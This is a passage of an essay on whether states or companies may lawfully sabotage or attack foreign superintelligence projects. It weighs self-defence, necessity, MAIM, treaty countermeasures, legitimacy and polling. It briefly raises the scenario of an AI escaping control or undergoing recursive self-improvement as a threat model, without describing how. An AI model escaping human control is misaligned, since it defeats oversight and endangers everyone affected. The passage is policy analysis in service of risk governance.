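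A cyberattack can count as an armed attack if it does enough damage. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice used an operation's "scale and effects" to judge whether it was an armed attack. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) notes that several states, including Australia, France and the United States, judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences. A hack that ruined all of a country's data centres might therefore give that country a right to respond with force, while one that delayed a single training run probably wouldn't.

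### Whether building superintelligence counts as an attack

Building a dangerous machine isn't an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. Attacking an unfinished AI would also fail Webster's test for anticipatory self-defense, because other countries still have time to negotiate.

People who favour early action can reply that Webster's test is too narrow for modern weapons. Britain's government also considers whether a state will get another chance to defend itself effectively. If a recursion would soon make its owner invulnerable, its rivals' last chance to defend themselves might come before the recursion starts. But the rivals would also have to show that the owner was going to attack them, and from outside, a government that wanted AI for conquest could look much like one that wanted it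 for medical research.

The law of self-defence fits the fear of losing control of an AI even less well, because it covers responses to attacks, and an AI's escape would be an accident. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, discusses a disputed doctrine that allows force against a non-state group when its host government is unwilling or unable to deal with it. The doctrine might apply to a private lab whose AI had already attacked another country, but not to a lab that had merely been careless.

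A plea of necessity comes closer, because it sometimes allows a state to infringe another's rights if it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. When the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker, ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn its oil, and no government protested. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. But the Court rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers were too uncertain, and said that the state pleading necessity isn't the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. Necessity also can't excuse breaches of the most basic rules of international law, which most lawyers think include the ban on aggression.

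### Aggression or unlawful coercion

Hendrycks and colleagues call a bid for unilateral AI dominance "aggressive". Their view has some moral force, because a state that could disable every other state's arsenal could impose its terms without fighting.

The legal definition of aggression is narrower. In 1974 the UN General Assembly defined it as the use of armed force and gave examples such as invasion, bombing and blockade, but not seeking a technological lead. A saboteur may also be less innocent than the argument assumes, because it might want to delay its rival so that it can finish first.

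Critics of sabotage have the stronger legal case while no treaty exists. States may not coerce one another over matters that each is free to decide for itself, and AI research is currently such a matter. The threats in MAIM also pose a legal problem, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful in circumstances where using it would be.

States have sabotaged dangerous programs anyway. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear program. These cases provide little legal support for sabotaging an AI program, since the Allies were already at war with Germany, and governments that hack nuclear programs in peacetime seldom admit it.

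A treaty would strengthen the legal case for sabotage. If a state broke its promise to limit AI, injured members could take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but are allowed as a way to make a wrongdoer comply. Countermeasures can't involve force, and their effects should be reversible where possible, so temporarily shutting down a cluster would be easier to justify than wrecking its chips. The treaty couldn't simply make airstrikes legal, though, because a state's duties under the UN Charter override its duties under other treaties.

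### A project that its owner denies

Suppose satellites photograph a large new computing centre on a military base in a nuclear-armed country. A defector says AI systems inside are designing their successors, but the government says the building is for weather forecasting.

In the earlier example of intelligence services watching 1,000 projects, 18 of the 67 they flagged, or about 27 per cent, were real attempts at recursion. If a defector is four times as likely to tell this story when it is true as when it is false, the chance that this project is a real attempt rises to about 60 per cent. Inspectors could provide much stronger evidence. If they recognised 90 per cent of real recursions and wrongly accused 2 per cent of harmless projects, a positive finding would raise the chance from 60 to 99 per cent, and a negative one would lower it to 13 per cent.

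| Route | Who decides | Evidence | Who bears the main risk of retaliation | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its directors | Whatever its staff and AI can find | People in its host country | The host government, if it finds out in time |
| Leading state or alliance | Its leaders | Mostly secret intelligence | Its citizens and allies | Its own legislature or courts, probably too late |
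| MAIM | Each rival for itself | Mostly secret intelligence | The saboteur's citizens, or those of a country blamed by mistake | Nobody outside the saboteur's government |
| Verified agreement | The council for inspections, individual members for attacks | Inspections and intelligence | The attacking members' citizens | The council, but only after an attack and by consensus |

The company fails most of the tests. It would be acting on odds of about 60 per cent, and its directors could never compensate a city destroyed by nuclear retaliation. Whether the company's government was legally responsible would matter little to the people living there.

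A democracy's leaders at least answer to voters, and journalists and courts may expose their mistakes. But Buchanan and Keohane warn that these checks make leaders accountable to their own citizens, not to foreigners. They are also sceptical of letting a coalition of democracies authorise force, because China and Russia would probably see the coalition as a hostile alliance. One proposal for such a coalition barred its members from using force against each other but let them use it against outsiders. An AI alliance that closed foreign labs and kept its own open would face a similar complaint.

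Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is roughly fair, since each side can sabotage the other's AI program. But if one state accuses another of using its computers to develop AI, and the accused says they are for weather forecasting, no third party can settle the dispute.

Under a verified agreement, the accused state would have consented to inspections before anyone suspected it. But Buchanan and Keohane think an institution loses legitimacy if its own rules predictably defeat its purpose. The draft treaty lets the United States and China veto inspections, and by that standard the veto would damage the council's authority as well as its effectiveness.

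Buchanan and Keohane also propose a way for fragile democracies to consent to intervention in advance. An elected government would authorise chosen partners to intervene if someone overthrew it by force, and could withdraw that permission at any time. An AI treaty would need stricter limits on withdrawal, because otherwise a government could withdraw its consent the day before it started a forbidden training run.

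*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), an earlier essay by Buchanan and Keohane, suggests a way to hold states accountable both for attacking and for opposing an attack. A state that wanted to attack would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterwards. The attackers would face sanctions if the target turned out to contain weather computers, and the states that had opposed action would face them if it contained a recursion. This would discourage careless accusations and vetoes, but after a nuclear war or the escape of a superintelligence there might be nobody left to carry out the review.

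### Countries without a vote

Nine UN members have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear war could kill people in all of the other 184. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people worldwide, mainly because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Such estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much would burn, but people far from the fighting clearly have an interest in preventing such a war.

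They have few ways to protect that interest. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In 2014 the Marshall Islands asked the International Court of Justice to rule that all nine nuclear powers had failed in their duty to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and in 2016 it dismissed the cases against them without deciding whether they had broken the law.

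People in the same countries could also die if nobody stops a dangerous AI, so giving each country a veto over enforcement wouldn't necessarily protect them. An AI treaty could instead give these countries some elected seats on its council, access to inspection reports and a vote on the limits. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the treaty should also let independent experts and campaigners examine the council's decisions, because governments don't always represent the people at risk.

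### What Americans tell pollsters

Opinion surveys can show whether people regard an authority as legitimate. Pollsters have mostly surveyed Americans, who clearly want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

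Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered people four options for American AI companies. Thirty per cent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said they should slow down. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe.

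Support for a ban is harder to judge. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) describes majority support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters wanted developers to build advanced AI under binding standards, keep it under human control and be able to stop it. That survey covered 1,007 likely voters online in June and had a margin of error of 4.2 points, according to the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

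People are less sure whom to trust. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. Those who worried most about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. A company planning a pivotal act could expect little public support, since 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

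Worry about China also limits how much restraint people will accept. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents to a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they were split on slowing down if America might fall behind. A treaty could ease that conflict by slowing both countries. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found majorities in both parties for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. A treaty on superintelligence would require more than such a ban, and people who want American companies to slow down do not necessarily accept the risk of nuclear war over a foreign data centre.

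Some campaigners want public consent before anyone builds superintelligence. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) quotes a 2025 statement, signed by about 68,000 people, that calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify which country's public would have to agree.

### When survival seems to be at stake

A developer that thinks everyone is about to die might say it has no time to ask for consent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life obliges states to guard against extinction from AI, because no scientific or military goal could justify that outcome. This is a good reason for governments to restrain their own developers, but it doesn't give them authority over developers in other countries.

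Buchanan and Keohane think that, in an emergency, an institution might still be legitimate if it fails one or two of their tests, as long as there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be terrible, and it is able and willing to correct its faults. A treaty organisation with a bad voting rule might qualify, but a company that had just disabled everyone else's AI would struggle to meet the last condition, because nobody could make it correct its faults.

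A government that lost its AI to a pivotal act could also claim that its survival was at stake. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice couldn't decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in such an extreme case of self-defence.

Mistaken actors can make the same argument just as sincerely. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 to keep Saddam Hussein from getting weapons of mass destruction, but found no active nuclear program and no chemical or biological stockpiles. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that after this disaster, getting even Americans to agree on another preventive war would be "close to impossible". In 2025, the United States bombed Iran without the Security Council's approval.

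Requiring agreement from several governments can prevent many mistakes. Ten governments might each have a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for an emergency. If any of them may act alone, the chance of a needless attack is about 40 per cent, but if three must agree, it is about 1 per cent. When the danger is real and each government has an 80 per cent chance of recognising it, at least three will almost certainly agree. All ten would agree only 11 per cent of the time, so giving every government a veto would usually prevent a necessary response.

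These figures hold only if the governments judge independently. Before the Iraq war, several intelligence services relied on the same Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose story about mobile biological weapons laboratories was false. If three governments believed the same defector about the weather computers, their agreement would add little evidence.

A recursion might also move too fast for governments to compare evidence. They could save time by agreeing beforehand on what counts as an emergency and what response it permits. Scher and colleagues write the use of force into their treaty because specifying when members may use it could help prevent misuse.

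### Whether legitimacy prevents retaliation

A fair decision may be safer as well as morally better. Buchanan and Keohane think an institution seen as illegitimate is more likely to provoke a backlash. Leaders may find it easier to obey a council they helped to create than a rival's ultimatum, because they can comply without appearing to surrender. If so, a council's decision would lower two terms in the earlier formula for the risk of retaliation: *a*, the chance that leaders see an attack on their vital interests, and perhaps *u*, the chance that they use their weapons.

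Legitimacy may do even more to restrain the target's allies. If the target has a 10 per cent chance of responding with nuclear weapons, and each of its two allies independently has a 5 per cent chance, the risk of at least one nuclear response is about 19 per cent. If a legitimate process persuaded both allies to stay out, the risk would fall to 10 per cent, even if the target remained just as likely to respond.

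In 1990 the Security Council authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the Soviet Union, long one of Iraq's main arms suppliers, voted in favour. Iraq still fired missiles at Saudi Arabia and at Israel, which wasn't part of the coalition.

A government with no say in the decision has even less reason to respect it. When the UN Security Council called on member states to help South Korea in 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings, partly because the government in Taiwan held China's seat. Beijing rejected the Council's authority and sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to fight the UN forces that autumn.
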